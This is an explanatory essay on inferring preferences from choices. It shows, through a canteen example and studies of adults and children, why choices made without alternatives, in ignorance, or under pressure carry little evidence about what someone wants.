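# When a choice does not show a preference: unavailable options, ignorance and coercion as tests of preference inference

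## How a choice can be evidence of a preference

Preference inference means working out what someone wants from what they do. Economists infer preferences from purchases, engineers now build software that infers them from recorded behaviour, and ordinary people infer them all day, usually without noticing. A choice reflects the chooser's wants only to the extent that those wants determined it. People often choose as they do largely because the better option is unavailable, they have never heard of it, or someone is pressuring them.

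An office worker comes back from the canteen with soup. She may have known that there was also curry and been free to take either. But the curry may have sold out, or been served at a hatch she didn't know existed. Or she may have seen the curry, but her boss had forbidden her to take it. Someone who sees only her tray can't tell these four cases apart.

Only the scene with curry freely on offer plainly shows a preference for soup. A curry lover in her place would usually have chosen curry, so choosing soup is evidence that she prefers it. If the curry had sold out, a curry lover who needed to eat would have taken soup too, and so would one who had never heard of the hatch. Her choice is not evidence of a preference in those scenes. Most curry lovers would obey the boss's order but a few would not, so choosing soup under orders is still weak evidence.

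### Choice, choice set, belief, preference

"Choice" can mean deliberation or the act that ends it. Economists mean the act, as the philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman explains in his chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, and they treat it as the product of constraints, beliefs and preferences. Here, too, the choice is her act of taking the soup.

The choice set is the set of options she could actually have taken. A constraint is a fact about the situation that removes an option from that set. The curry selling out is a constraint. Her not knowing about the hatch is not, because she could have walked round the corner, and neither is the boss's order, because she could have disobeyed it. The hatch scene instead changes her beliefs, meaning whatever she takes to be true about her options, including which ones exist. Ignorance covers not knowing of an option, being unsure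 what it is, and being wrong about it. The boss's order is pressure, which is something that makes one option more likely whatever she prefers. If a threat backs the order, the pressure is coercion.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". Because the evaluation is comparative, a person's choice of lunch can be evidence that she likes soup more than curry but very little evidence of whether she likes soup. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2023) argues that preference rankings in economics are also "total", meaning that they take in everything that bears on the choice apart from beliefs and constraints.

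On that total reading, her choice in the scene with the boss shows that she prefers soup and a quiet afternoon to curry and a row. This is correct, but it doesn't help someone decide what to cook for her. The lunch example is about how she ranks the two dishes as food, regardless of the boss. Philosophers call this narrower kind of ranking, in one respect only, a partial preference. Much confusion about pressured choices comes from switching between the total ranking and the partial one.

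### Revealed preference and its critics

One school of economics tried to do without the inference. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to rebuild the theory of consumer choice without reference to anything in the consumer's head. According to Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, the main motive was that economists widely thought utility impossible to measure, which left the theory resting on something nobody could observe. Choices can be observed, so Samuelson's approach, later called revealed preference theory, defines preference through choice: if a consumer takes soup when she could have taken curry, she has revealed that she prefers soup or is indifferent.

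For this to yield a sensible ranking, her choices have to be consistent, and the usual condition is the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, if she takes soup from a set that also contains curry, she never takes only curry from any set that contains both. Let xRy mean that she takes x from some set that also contains y. Hausman's chapter sketches a proof that, given the weak axiom and choices from every set of options, R ranks every pair of options and contains no cycles of strict preference, and what she takes from any set is exactly what R ranks highest in it, so she acts as if she were maximising something.

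The theory handles the sold-out curry correctly. Its definition applies only "when she might have taken curry", so an observer who has the choice set right will conclude nothing from her taking soup. The definition fails in the hatch case, where curry was in the choice set and her taking soup therefore counts as revealing that she does not prefer curry. Hausman gives the example of Romeo, who takes poison beside Juliet, believing her dead. He could in fact have eloped with her, so if choice defines preference, he preferred death to eloping with Juliet, which is absurd.

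A defender of revealed preference can answer that economists use "preference" as a technical term, and that Romeo did prefer death in that sense. Hausman replies that economists do not stick to this sense. Shares in private prisons rose sharply when Donald Trump won the presidency, because Hillary Clinton had proposed to close the prisons. To explain the rise, an economist has to cite investors' beliefs as well as their preference for higher returns, and investors cannot directly choose a higher return. Other defenders appeal to hypothetical choices, saying that someone prefers curry if she would choose it were it on offer. But nobody can observe a hypothetical choice, and what she would choose still depends on what she would believe at the time. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) wanted economists to abandon the notion of revealed preference entirely.

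In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Amartya Sen (1993) argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking at something outside the choices, such as the chooser's aims or the norms she follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case of the kind he had in mind. Erna, a dinner guest, can take the last apple in the bowl or take nothing, and she takes nothing. Had there been an orange as well, she would have taken the apple. Her choices seem inconsistent until we know that polite guests leave the last piece of fruit. Knowing this, we can also see that her refusal was poor evidence that she dislikes apples. Similarly, someone in a canteen might leave the last portion of curry because a colleague is behind her in the queue.

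Sen's objections are still disputed. Hédoin, in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, describes a modern school that finds them harmless because, in its view, the theory never denied that people have motives. Several philosophers have also defended the view that preferences in economics are only patterns in choice, and Beck argues against them. The lunch example does not require settling that question. Even someone who thinks a preference is only a pattern needs to know what was on the counter, and what the diner thought was there, to predict tomorrow's tray from today's. So Sen and Hausman seem right at least that a choice is evidence of a preference only together with assumptions about options and beliefs.

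### The softmax rule and its inversion

Revealed preference theory is also all-or-nothing, and people are not. Someone who prefers soup will now and then take curry. Psychologists and economists mostly handle this with the softmax rule, also called the Luce choice rule after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. In the notation of Jern, Lucas and Kemp, in *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, who tested the rule against people's judgments about choices between bags of candy, it reads

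$$P(c = o_j \mid u, F) = \frac{\exp(U_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} \exp(U_k)}$$

Here c is the choice, o_j is the jth of the n options in the choice set, and F lists those options and their features. The chooser's utilities, u, are numbers for how much she wants each feature, and U_j is the sum of the utilities of option j's features. The vertical bar means "given", and exp(U) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power U. The sum in the denominator covers every option in the choice set, so the probabilities add up to one.

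Only the order of the utilities matters in the ranking theory above, but the softmax rule also depends on the gaps between them. If soup and curry are the only options and soup's utility is 2.2 higher, she chooses soup 90% of the time. If their utilities are equal, she chooses each half the time.

*The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) gives a reason for using the exponential. It assumes that people always take the option they value most, but that an onlooker can't see everything they value. If the hidden part follows a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the onlooker should expect exactly the softmax probabilities. The soup lover who takes curry one day in ten may therefore be choosing correctly each time, for a reason the onlooker can't see, such as a cold. Econometricians have long used such models to predict which cars and refrigerators people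 buy.

The rule runs from preferences to choices. An observer needs the opposite direction, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

$$P(u \mid c, F) = \frac{P(c \mid u, F)\,P(u)}{P(c \mid F)}$$

P(u) is the prior, how probable the observer thought a given set of utilities was before seeing anything. P(c | u, F) is the likelihood, which the softmax rule provides. P(c | F) is the probability of that choice averaged over all the preferences she might have had, and the left-hand side is the posterior, the observer's revised opinion. F, the description of the options, appears in every term except the prior, so a mistake about what was on the counter affects the rest of the calculation.

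### The free lunch worked through

Suppose there are two types of person, one preferring soup and the other curry, and that the observer thinks them equally likely. Each type takes the preferred dish 90% of the time when both are on offer and nothing interferes. The worker takes soup. The probability that she prefers soup is then

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9$$

up from 0.5. That the answer equals the 90% in the assumptions is an accident of the even prior. If only one person in five prefers soup, the same lunch raises the probability from 0.2 to about 0.69.

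The likelihood ratio is the probability of the choice if she prefers soup divided by its probability if she prefers curry, and it is the same whatever the observer's prior. Here it is 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times this ratio, so even odds become 9 to 1 and odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 4. Equivalently, the choice adds ln 9, about 2.2, to the log odds of a soup preference. The ratio captures all the evidence in the choice. When the curry has sold out, she must take soup whichever she prefers, so the ratio is 1 to 1. The choice is then no evidence for either preference, and the probability stays at 0.5. With the boss's order, the ratio is between 1 to 1 and 9 to 1, depending on how strongly the order influences people who prefer curry.

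Alan Jern's online textbook chapter *Social cognition* illustrates the same point with fruit. Rue takes a bag with a peach, an apple and an orange, and turns down a banana. Jules takes a single peach and turns down an apple, an orange and a banana together. If every fruit is worth 1 unit of utility to them, the softmax rule gives Rue's choice a probability of 0.881 and Jules's 0.119. If peaches are worth 4 units instead, the probabilities are 0.993 and 0.731. Dividing each person's second probability by their first gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 for Rue and about 6 for Jules. Rue's choice is almost no evidence that she values peaches more than other fruit, because nearly anyone would take three fruits over one. Jules's choice is stronger evidence because she gave up three fruits to get a peach.

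### Who or what draws the inference

Inverse planning extends the lunch calculation to whole courses of action, and often to beliefs as well as preferences. The observer assumes a model of how people plan and uses Bayes' rule to infer what led someone to act as they did. In the version by Julian Jara-Ettinger and his collaborators that Jern's chapter describes, the utility of a plan is the reward from its outcome minus the cost of carrying it out. Taking a peach that is within reach is therefore weaker evidence of liking peaches when the banana is on a high shelf in another room than when both fruits are within reach. Cognitive scientists use inverse planning mainly as a theory of how human observers make such inferences. In Jara-Ettinger's experiments, people watched an agent cross a grid and rated what its route implied about costs and rewards. The full model fitted their ratings better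 than simpler alternatives.

Engineers use a related method called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a program to maximise a numerical reward that a designer has specified. The inverse version starts from recordings of someone's behaviour, such as a driver's, and searches for a reward that would make those actions sensible, usually so that a machine can then pursue it. Many rewards fit the same recording. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because no action is then worse than another. Designers therefore have to add assumptions about the chooser, and the softmax rule is a common one.

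A reward model trained on comparisons is simpler. People look at two outputs, typically two answers from a chatbot, and mark the better one. The model gives each output a score, and in the standard version the softmax rule, applied to a choice set of two, gives the probability that a person picks the first. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded picks as probable as possible, and developers then use the scores to train the chatbot. The term "reward learning" covers both this method and inverse reinforcement learning. Such a data set would record the worker's lunch as "soup over curry", without recording whether curry was available.

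A language model asked for a judgment has no choice rule written into it. It receives the canteen story as text, with a question such as how likely the worker is to prefer soup. Its answer comes from training on a very large body of text, much of it written by people who know that a diner with no alternative has shown no preference. Only experiments can show whether the model's answers change as Bayes' rule requires.

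### Acting on a preference that was never there

Beck borrows a case from the philosopher Johanna Thoma in which Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi, mistaking it for avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will predict Sam's next meal badly. Acting on that conclusion is worse, because welfare economics, as Hausman's chapter describes it, aims to help people move up their own preference rankings, and someone who has the ranking reversed will move them down it instead.

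Repeated choices can make this error larger. Suppose the worker takes soup five days running because the curry has always gone by the time she arrives. If the canteen's ordering system treats each lunch as a free and independent choice, it multiplies the odds by 9 each day and reaches 59,049 to 1 that she prefers soup. The correct odds are still even. If the system then orders less curry, the curry runs out earlier, more people take soup, and the new records appear to confirm the old ones.

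Observing more lunches of the same kind will not solve this problem. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) argued that an observer cannot work out what is good for people from choices alone, however many choices there are and however rational the choosers, and that some further assumption or other kind of data is always necessary. In the canteen, the missing data is the time when the curry ran out, which would be easy to record.

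## Choices made when nothing else was available

An option is unavailable when the chooser could not have taken it, whatever she wanted. If the canteen worker arrives after the curry has sold out and has to eat something, her choice set contains only soup. The sum in the denominator of the softmax rule then has a single term:

$$P(\text{soup} \mid u, F) = \frac{\exp(U_{\text{soup}})}{\exp(U_{\text{soup}})} = 1$$

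This holds for any utilities, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and the probability that she prefers soup stays at 0.5, or whatever value the observer started with.

Curry that sells out early is probably still popular, so the empty pot might lead an observer new to the canteen to conclude that fewer people prefer soup than expected. But this changes the observer's prior, and it would apply equally to a worker who had stayed at her desk.

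The ratio is exactly 1 only because she has to eat. Suppose instead that she can skip lunch, and that skipping has a utility of 0, the dish she prefers 4.4 and the other dish 2.2. With only soup on the counter, she takes it 98.8% of the time if she prefers soup and 90% of the time if she prefers curry. The ratio is now 1.1, and taking soup raises the probability that she prefers it from 0.5 to 0.52. Her choice is mainly evidence that she likes soup better than going hungry. A scenario in which a choice carries no evidence therefore has to rule out refusing as well.

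### High cost and shared features

Suppose the curry is still available, but in another building ten minutes away. She could fetch it, so it stays in her choice set, and the walk only lowers its utility. The table shows the results for different reductions in utility, in the same units as the gap of 2.2 between the two dishes.

| Cost of fetching curry | Takes soup if she prefers soup | Takes soup if she prefers curry | Likelihood ratio | Probability that she prefers soup |
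|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 9 | 0.90 |
| 2.2 | 98.8% | 50% | 2.0 | 0.66 |
| 4.4 | 99.9% | 90% | 1.1 | 0.53 |
| Curry unavailable | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.50 |

As the penalty for the walk increases, the evidence from each soup lunch approaches zero but never reaches it. At a penalty of 4.4, about 21 soup lunches in a row provide as much evidence as one free choice. When the curry is unavailable, no number of soup lunches can provide that much evidence.

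When getting the curry requires a walk, she might still fetch it, and that would be very strong evidence that she prefers it. If the walk lowers the curry's value to her by 2.2, she makes it half the time if she prefers curry and about 1.2% of the time if she prefers soup. Fetching the curry therefore favours a curry preference by about 41 to 1, compared with only 9 to 1 for choosing it at a single counter. An observer can't get this evidence on a day when the curry has sold out. Observers can easily mistake one situation for the other, and robots make the same kind of error when their designers assume the wrong choice set.

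A different way for a choice to be uninformative is for every option to share the feature in question. If the counter has only tomato soup and lentil soup, the worker has a real choice, but she gets soup either way. Let u_s, u_t and u_l be the utilities of soup, tomato and lentils. The probability that she takes the tomato soup is

$$\frac{\exp(u_s + u_t)}{\exp(u_s + u_t) + \exp(u_s + u_l)} = \frac{\exp(u_t)}{\exp(u_t) + \exp(u_l)}$$

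Both options are soup, so the utility of soup cancels. Her choice is evidence that she prefers tomato to lentils, with a likelihood ratio that may be well above 1, but it isn't evidence about how much she likes soup. The cancellation depends on adding up the utilities of the separate features, so it fails for someone who likes lentils in a salad but can't stand them in soup.

### Four hard cases

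In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), John Locke imagined a man who wakes up in a room with someone he has long wanted to see. Somebody has locked the door without his knowing, and he gladly stays. Locke's point was that the man stays voluntarily although he is not free to leave. His staying does not show an observer that he wants to stay, because he would be in the room in any case. But he could try the handle even though he could not leave, and a man who wanted to leave and thought the door was unlocked would have tried it. That he never does so suggests that he wants to stay.

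Whether a constraint removes the evidence also depends on which act the observer sees. The worker might ask for soup before anyone tells her that the curry has gone. Her request is as good evidence of her preference as a free choice, with a ratio of 9 to 1, because she could have asked for curry. Someone who sees only her tray learns nothing about her preference, because she would have ended up with soup even if she had asked for curry.

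Sometimes the missing option is one the chooser would never have taken. If the kitchen runs out of tripe, which soup lovers and curry lovers dislike equally, taking soup over curry still favours a soup preference by 9 to 1. If the curry has sold out instead, taking soup is not evidence of a soup preference, even when the worker does prefer soup and would have taken it anyway, because a curry lover would have taken it too. An observer who already knows that she would have taken soup anyway must know it from something other than today's lunch.

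The worker could also have set up the constraint herself. Suppose she puts only enough money on her canteen card for soup. She can't buy curry when she reaches the counter, so taking soup there tells us nothing more about her preferences. Loading the card does give evidence, because she could have added enough for curry, but it need not show that she prefers the taste of soup. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected to want to steer towards the Sirens, and the worker may likewise keep curry out of reach because she finds it hard to resist. In that case, her total preference is for a soup lunch, even though she has a partial preference for the taste of curry.

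Aesop's fox, unable to reach some grapes, decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster built his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) around the fable and used the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that people have unknowingly fitted to what they can get. After a year of sold-out curry, the worker may have come to prefer soup. Her having soup on a sold-out day is still no evidence of this, because it is equally likely whichever she prefers, though an observer who knows that people adapt should start with a higher prior that she prefers soup. If the curry comes back and she still chooses soup, that is ordinary evidence that she now prefers it.

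Her liking for soup is not evidence of what she would have preferred if the curry had never run out, and this was Elster's concern. He argued that an arrangement cannot be justified by the fact that it satisfies wants it produced. A manager who declined to order more curry because the staff had grown to like soup would be arguing in a circle. One can object that every preference has some history, and that it would be high-handed to ignore a settled liking for soup because of how she acquired it. Elster partly allowed for this, since he did not object to people deliberately training themselves to want what they can have. Her present preference is enough to predict what she will choose tomorrow, but its history matters to someone deciding whether to bring the curry back.

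### How students ranked 47 choices

*People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) tested whether people infer preferences from choices as the softmax rule and Bayes' rule require. Each of 85 undergraduates received 47 cards, each showing someone's choice of one bag of candy from one to five bags, with coloured rectangles for the different candies. The chosen bag always contained candy X. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested a preference for X, with ties allowed. For 42 of the students, sets of electric shocks to different parts of the body replaced the bags of candy, and the question was how well the chooser tolerated shock X.

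The researchers compared the students' average order with the order from an inverse model, which runs the softmax rule backwards. They did not fit the model to the students' answers, and it started from the same prior for every candy. They ranked the cards by the model's estimated utility of X and, separately, by the probability that X was the chooser's favourite. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the students and the model ordered the cards identically. For candy, the correlation was 0.98 on both measures. For shocks, it was 0.90 using estimated utility and 0.93 using the probability that X was the most tolerable shock.

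The highest average rank, 44.4 out of 47, went to someone who chose a single piece of X over a bag with all four other candies. Someone who chose X and three other candies over a single piece, as almost anyone would have, ranked much lower, at 12.6.

Two simpler models did much worse. One ranked each choice only by how probable it would be if X were the chooser's favourite. Its rankings correlated negatively with the students', at -0.51 for candy and -0.28 for shocks. Jern and colleagues attribute this mainly to the fact that it left out other explanations for a choice, such as there having been nothing else to take. A person who loves X is certain to take the only bag on offer, so this model gives that choice its maximum score. In the canteen, the equivalent mistake is to conclude that she loves soup because a soup lover would certainly have taken it, without asking what a curry lover would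 have done.

The other simple model ranked choices by how surprising they were, averaged over all the preferences a person might have. It reached 0.74 for candy and 0.59 for shocks. One of its errors concerned a card with four bags, all containing X. The choice counts as surprising because a random pick would hit the chosen bag only a quarter of the time, but the person would have got X from any bag.

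The full model ranks the cards by estimated utility and puts that card in joint last place with 12 others. Cards 1 to 5 have only one bag, and cards 6 to 13 have several bags that all contain X. In all 13 cases, the estimated utility of X stays at its starting value. If the students had agreed with the model, each of the 13 cards would have had an average place of 7. Instead, the single-bag cards averaged between 4.2 and 6.3, and the cards with X in every bag averaged between 10.3 and 12.3. The shock version produced a similar gap.

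Jern and colleagues suggest that the students may have grouped the single-bag cards together because a single bag makes it obvious that no choice took place. This seems plausible, since to see that the other eight cards are equally uninformative, one has to compare the bags and notice that X cancels, as soup did on the tomato and lentil menu. But a ranking has no zero point, so the students may have seen some evidence for X in those eight cards, or they may have seen none and put the plainest cases at the bottom. Asking them to rate the probability of a preference would have made clear which it was.

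The shock results were also less uniform than the correlations suggest. After the researchers excluded five outliers from the whole experiment, 39 students remained in the shock version. For 21 of them, a rule using a single feature of the choice, such as the number of options turned down, fitted better than the inverse model. The students may also have understood the question differently. Someone who accepts shocks A and X together when she could have had B alone probably finds both A and X quite bearable, but her choice can't show which of the two she minds less. Ten students ranked the cards mostly by how bearable X seemed in itself, and 13 mostly by whether X seemed the most bearable of the shocks.

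For candy, such rules of thumb did worse. When the researchers fitted a regression with ten features to some of the cards and tested it on others, its average correlation was 0.77, against 0.98 for the inverse model on the same cards. The inverse model also explains where the rules come from and how to resolve conflicts between them. In a second experiment, 160 people each compared two choosers. In one pair, two rules conflicted because the first chooser had taken X with another candy but turned down more candy, while the second had taken X alone but turned down less. On average, people judged that the second chooser liked X more, as the model predicted.

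A third experiment tested what 30 people assume about how others choose. Participants treated a repeated choice as stronger evidence of a preference than a single one. If they had expected everyone always to take the best option, the repeat would have been certain and added no evidence. They evidently expected people to be somewhat inconsistent, as the softmax rule assumes. Giving repeated choices more weight is sensible when people choose freely, but not when the curry was sold out at every lunch. Researchers have since given the 47 choices to language models too.

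### What children make of a choice without alternatives

Children show some of this understanding before they start school. In *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People* (Kushnir, Xu and Wellman, 2010), three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five toys of one type, such as red discs, out of a box. Some children saw a box that held only red discs. For others, red discs made up either 50% or 18% of the toys, and the rest were blue flowers. Each child then picked the toy that Squirrel liked from a red disc, a blue flower and a yellow cylinder. A blind draw of five toys would produce all red discs every time from the first box, about once in 32 tries from the second and about once in 5,300 from the third.

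Over two rounds, children picked the toy that Squirrel had taken an average of 0.96 times when the box held nothing else, 1.29 times when it made up half the box and 1.67 times when it was rare. Guessing among three toys would give 0.67. The Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others* describes a similar result with toddlers aged 18 to 24 months, who watched an adult take five toys of one type and play happily with them. The toddlers inferred a preference for that type only if it had been scarce in the box. Experiments in which infants watch someone reach for an object test a related ability, which has more to do with what the person knows.

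The score of 0.96 for the uniform box is a little high if Squirrel's choice was uninformative. Lucas and colleagues note that the difference from guessing was not statistically significant, but they also offer an explanation in case it is real. Squirrel could have left the toys alone, so taking five of them was some evidence of liking them, just as taking the only soup is some evidence of liking it if the worker could skip lunch. Their model came closer to the children's answers when they added an unseen alternative to taking the toys. They predicted that the difference would disappear if children knew that Squirrel had to take something.

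Slightly older children can infer a preference from a single action. In *Young children infer preferences from a single action* (Pesowski, Denison and Friedman, 2016), three- and four-year-olds who were told about someone's choice between two toys were more likely to think that she preferred the worse one if she had taken it than if she had taken neither. From the age of five, children were less ready to infer that preference when a physical constraint kept her from getting the better toy. The constraint shifted answers by 1.11 standard deviations, a large effect. Five- and six-year-olds also made allowances when the better toy belonged to someone else, but had trouble seeing why it mattered if she didn't know about the better toy. Adults allowed for her ignorance but not for ownership.

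Amemiya, Heyman and Walker (2024), in *How barriers become invisible*, found that children have not mastered physical constraints by about six, contrary to what these results suggest. They told 133 children aged 5 to 12 about three girls, each on her first day at a different school. A teacher tells each girl that she has to pick a toy, which largely removes the option of refusing. One girl, Cody, takes a circle toy. In one version a triangle toy is on a tall shelf that she can't reach, and in another the circle is the only toy on the shelf. The children then had to say whether Cody liked the circle more than the triangle, and why. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if the child declined to infer a preference and mentioned the constraint.

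Some children heard that Bailey and Sam had faced the same constraint as Cody. In the tall-shelf version, 38% of these children answered correctly about Bailey, but only 11% did later about Cody. In the one-toy version, 27% answered correctly about Bailey and 27% about Cody. Other children heard that Bailey and Sam had been free to take either of two toys. In the tall-shelf version, these children did much better on Cody than the first group. In the one-toy version, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant. Children correctly answered a question about the shelves or the toys on 99% of trials, so they had not simply misunderstood the story.

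The researchers suggest that children stop seeing a constraint as a cause when it never varies. Children who have just watched two girls choose freely can easily imagine Cody with more options. Those who have seen only short girls and tall shelves may instead imagine Cody trying harder, and by the third story some said she could have asked the teacher for help. They were in effect treating the triangle as hard to get rather than unavailable. On that view, her taking the circle is weak evidence that she likes it more, as in the table above, but she would also take it if she liked both toys equally and the circle was easier to get.

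Children did no better with a single toy, which is more surprising because this is the clearest case of unavailability and the one that the students in the candy experiment put at the bottom. Amemiya and colleagues suggest that children who see just one toy may never think about alternatives, and may assume that people like what they have. The students were older, but they could also compare all 47 cards, many of which showed several bags. If contrast makes constraints easier to notice, the card-sorting task may have made adults look better at spotting them than they are when they see one choice at a time.

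The percentages are low partly because the scoring did not count children who declined to infer a preference but could not say why. The effect of age is uncertain. Amemiya, Heyman and Walker's *The Role of Alternatives in Children's Reasoning about Constrained Choices* (2022) analyzed the same children's yes-or-no answers separately from their reasons and found that seeing free choosers helped older children more. The 2024 analysis combined the two measures and found no such difference.

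Adults can overlook constraints in the same task. Amemiya, Heyman and Walker (2023), in *Emphasizing others' persistence can promote unwarranted social inferences in children and adults*, told 124 children and 135 adults a similar story, in which the better toy was out of reach and a girl didn't try to get it. Those who had first heard about other girls struggling to reach such a toy were more likely to conclude that she preferred the worse one. This happened even when the other girls had failed. Their failure should have made the better toy seem less available, so the mistake can't come entirely from thinking she could have got it. The researchers suspect that stories of persistence lead people to expect anyone who wants something to make a visible effort. They did not preregister their analysis, but the effect reappeared in another 120 adults who judged someone facing a different constraint.

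Stereotypes seem to have a similar effect. *Stereotypes Decrease Children's Tendency to Acknowledge Constraints on Choice* reports an experiment with 246 children aged 5 to 10, most of whom inferred a preference whether or not the chooser had any alternative. Five- and six-year-olds did this about equally for gender-neutral choices and stereotypical ones, like a girl playing with a doll. Nine- and ten-year-olds did it more when the choice fitted the stereotype.

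Some of those older children may have been reasoning correctly from a strong prior. Suppose a child thinks that 80% of girls prefer dolls. If a girl takes a doll when it is the only toy in the room, the child should still think there is an 80% chance that she prefers dolls. If she could have taken a truck instead, and girls who prefer dolls are nine times as likely to choose the doll as girls who don't, that chance rises to 97%. The child could reasonably say in both cases that the girl likes dolls more. A yes-or-no answer can't distinguish this child from one who ignored the constraint, but a probability rating for each case could.

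## Choices made in ignorance or error

If a worker has never heard of the curry hatch, her choice of soup over curry does not reflect her tastes, even though curry is in her choice set. She might instead know about the hatch but be unsure or mistaken about what it serves. These three kinds of ignorance affect the evidence about her preferences differently, so an observer who gives every uninformed choice the same reduced weight will be right about at most one of them.

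### Unaware, unsure and mistaken

If the worker has to eat and soup is the only dish she knows of, the probability that she prefers soup to curry stays at 0.5, as it does when the curry has sold out. Her ignorance removes only the evidence about the dish she doesn't know of. If she also walked past a salad bar, taking soup is still equally strong evidence that she prefers soup to salad.

Her ignorance of the hatch can be evidence of what she prefers. Suppose the hatch has been open for months, and 60% of people who prefer curry have found it, but only 30% of those who prefer soup. The fact that she hasn't found it then favours a soup preference by 70 to 40, which raises the probability of that preference from 0.5 to 0.64 before she chooses anything.

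Being unsure is a matter of degree. Suppose soup and curry stand side by side in two covered pots, and she has to take one without lifting the lid. She takes the pot that in fact holds soup. Let p be the probability she gave to its holding soup. The standard assumption is that an unsure chooser goes by expected utility, which is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by how probable she thinks it, all added up. With the usual gap of 2.2 between the dishes, the expected utility of the pot she took is 2.2(2p − 1) higher than the other's if she prefers soup, and lower by the same amount if she prefers curry. The softmax rule then gives

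$$\frac{P(\text{takes this pot} \mid \text{prefers soup})}{P(\text{takes this pot} \mid \text{prefers curry})} = e^{2.2(2p-1)} \approx 9^{\,2p-1}$$

| Her confidence that the pot holds soup (p) | Likelihood ratio | Probability that she prefers soup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1/9 | 0.10 |

(The middle rows of the first and last columns match only because of the numbers in this example.)

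In the bottom row, she is certain which pot is which, but she is wrong because the kitchen has swapped the labels. She takes the pot marked "curry" and comes back with soup. Someone who prefers curry does this 90% of the time and someone who prefers soup only 10%, so the probability that she prefers soup falls to 0.1. Her choice is evidence that she prefers curry, and it is as informative as a free and informed choice, so inferring less from it would be a mistake.

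### Inferring belief and preference together

The table assumes that the observer knows what she believed. Usually the observer has to work that out as well, from the same lunch. Inverse planning deals with this by adding her beliefs to the unknowns. Let w be a way the canteen might be, such as "the labels are right", and let b(w) be the probability she gives it. U_j(w) is the utility of option j if w is true, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Then

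$$P(c = o_j \mid u, b) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_w b(w)\,U_j(w)\Big)$$

$$P(u, b \mid c) \propto P(c \mid u, b)\,P(u, b)$$

The first line applies the softmax rule to expected utilities, including only the options she knows about. The second uses Bayes' rule to infer her preferences and beliefs jointly.

Suppose the observer knows about the swapped labels but not whether she does. A colleague may have warned her, and the observer thinks this as likely as not. She comes back with soup. Starting from even odds on her preference too, the probabilities of the four combinations are now:

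| | Knows about the swap | Trusts the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers soup | 45% | 5% |
| Prefers curry | 5% | 45% |

Each row and each column still adds up to 50%, so the observer knows no more than before about which dish she prefers or whether anyone warned her. But after seeing her lunch, the observer can use the answer to one question to help answer the other. The probability that she prefers soup rises to 0.9 if the colleague says they warned her, and falls to 0.1 if the observer learns that the colleague forgot.

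*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the example of Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He probably wanted a book and thought the library was open. But he may have been almost sure it was closed and needed the book so badly that he went anyway. A strong desire for the book can make up for a weak belief that the library is open, so the walk alone doesn't show how much he wanted it. If he arrives after hours carrying a book due back the next day, he may have known the library was closed and come to use the drop box.

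Further observations help most when they depend on only one of the unknowns. The worker learns what is in the pot when she eats. If she takes soup again the next day, now knowing which pot is which, the probability that she prefers soup rises to 0.9. The probability that she knew about the swap on the first day also rises, from 0.5 to 0.82, because someone who preferred soup and trusted the labels would probably have taken the other pot.

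It also helps to know what the worker could see and how hard she tried to find out more. If she knows there is a hatch but not what it serves, and doesn't go and look, that is some evidence that she is content with soup. Not looking is no such evidence if she has never heard of the hatch.

### A student among the food trucks

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum used animations of a student looking for lunch to test whether people draw such inferences. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) visit his campus, which has only two parking spots for them. From his office he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. In one animation he walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to eat at the Korean one.

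In the animation, a man walks past a Korean food truck, finds a Lebanese truck behind a building, and returns to the Korean one. A record of his lunches would list this as a choice of Korean over Lebanese. People who watched the animation concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although it was nowhere on campus. He probably would not have passed the Korean truck unless he hoped for something better, and he turned back when he found the Lebanese truck. His detour was evidence of both his preference for Mexican food and his false belief about where the truck was.

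The 16 participants rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had expected to find in the far spot. The researchers compared these ratings with the predictions of an inverse-planning model, in which the student updates his beliefs when a parking spot comes into view and each step slightly reduces his utility. They also tested simpler models. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) reported a fuller analysis, with different alternative models, in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. The figures below are correlations with the participants' average ratings.

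| Model | Desires, 2011 | Beliefs, 2011 | Desires, 2017 | Beliefs, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full inverse planning | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student knows where every truck is | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Student never updates his beliefs | 0.61 | 0.39 | | |
| Walking costs nothing | | | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Cues from movement alone | | | 0.62 | 0.77 |

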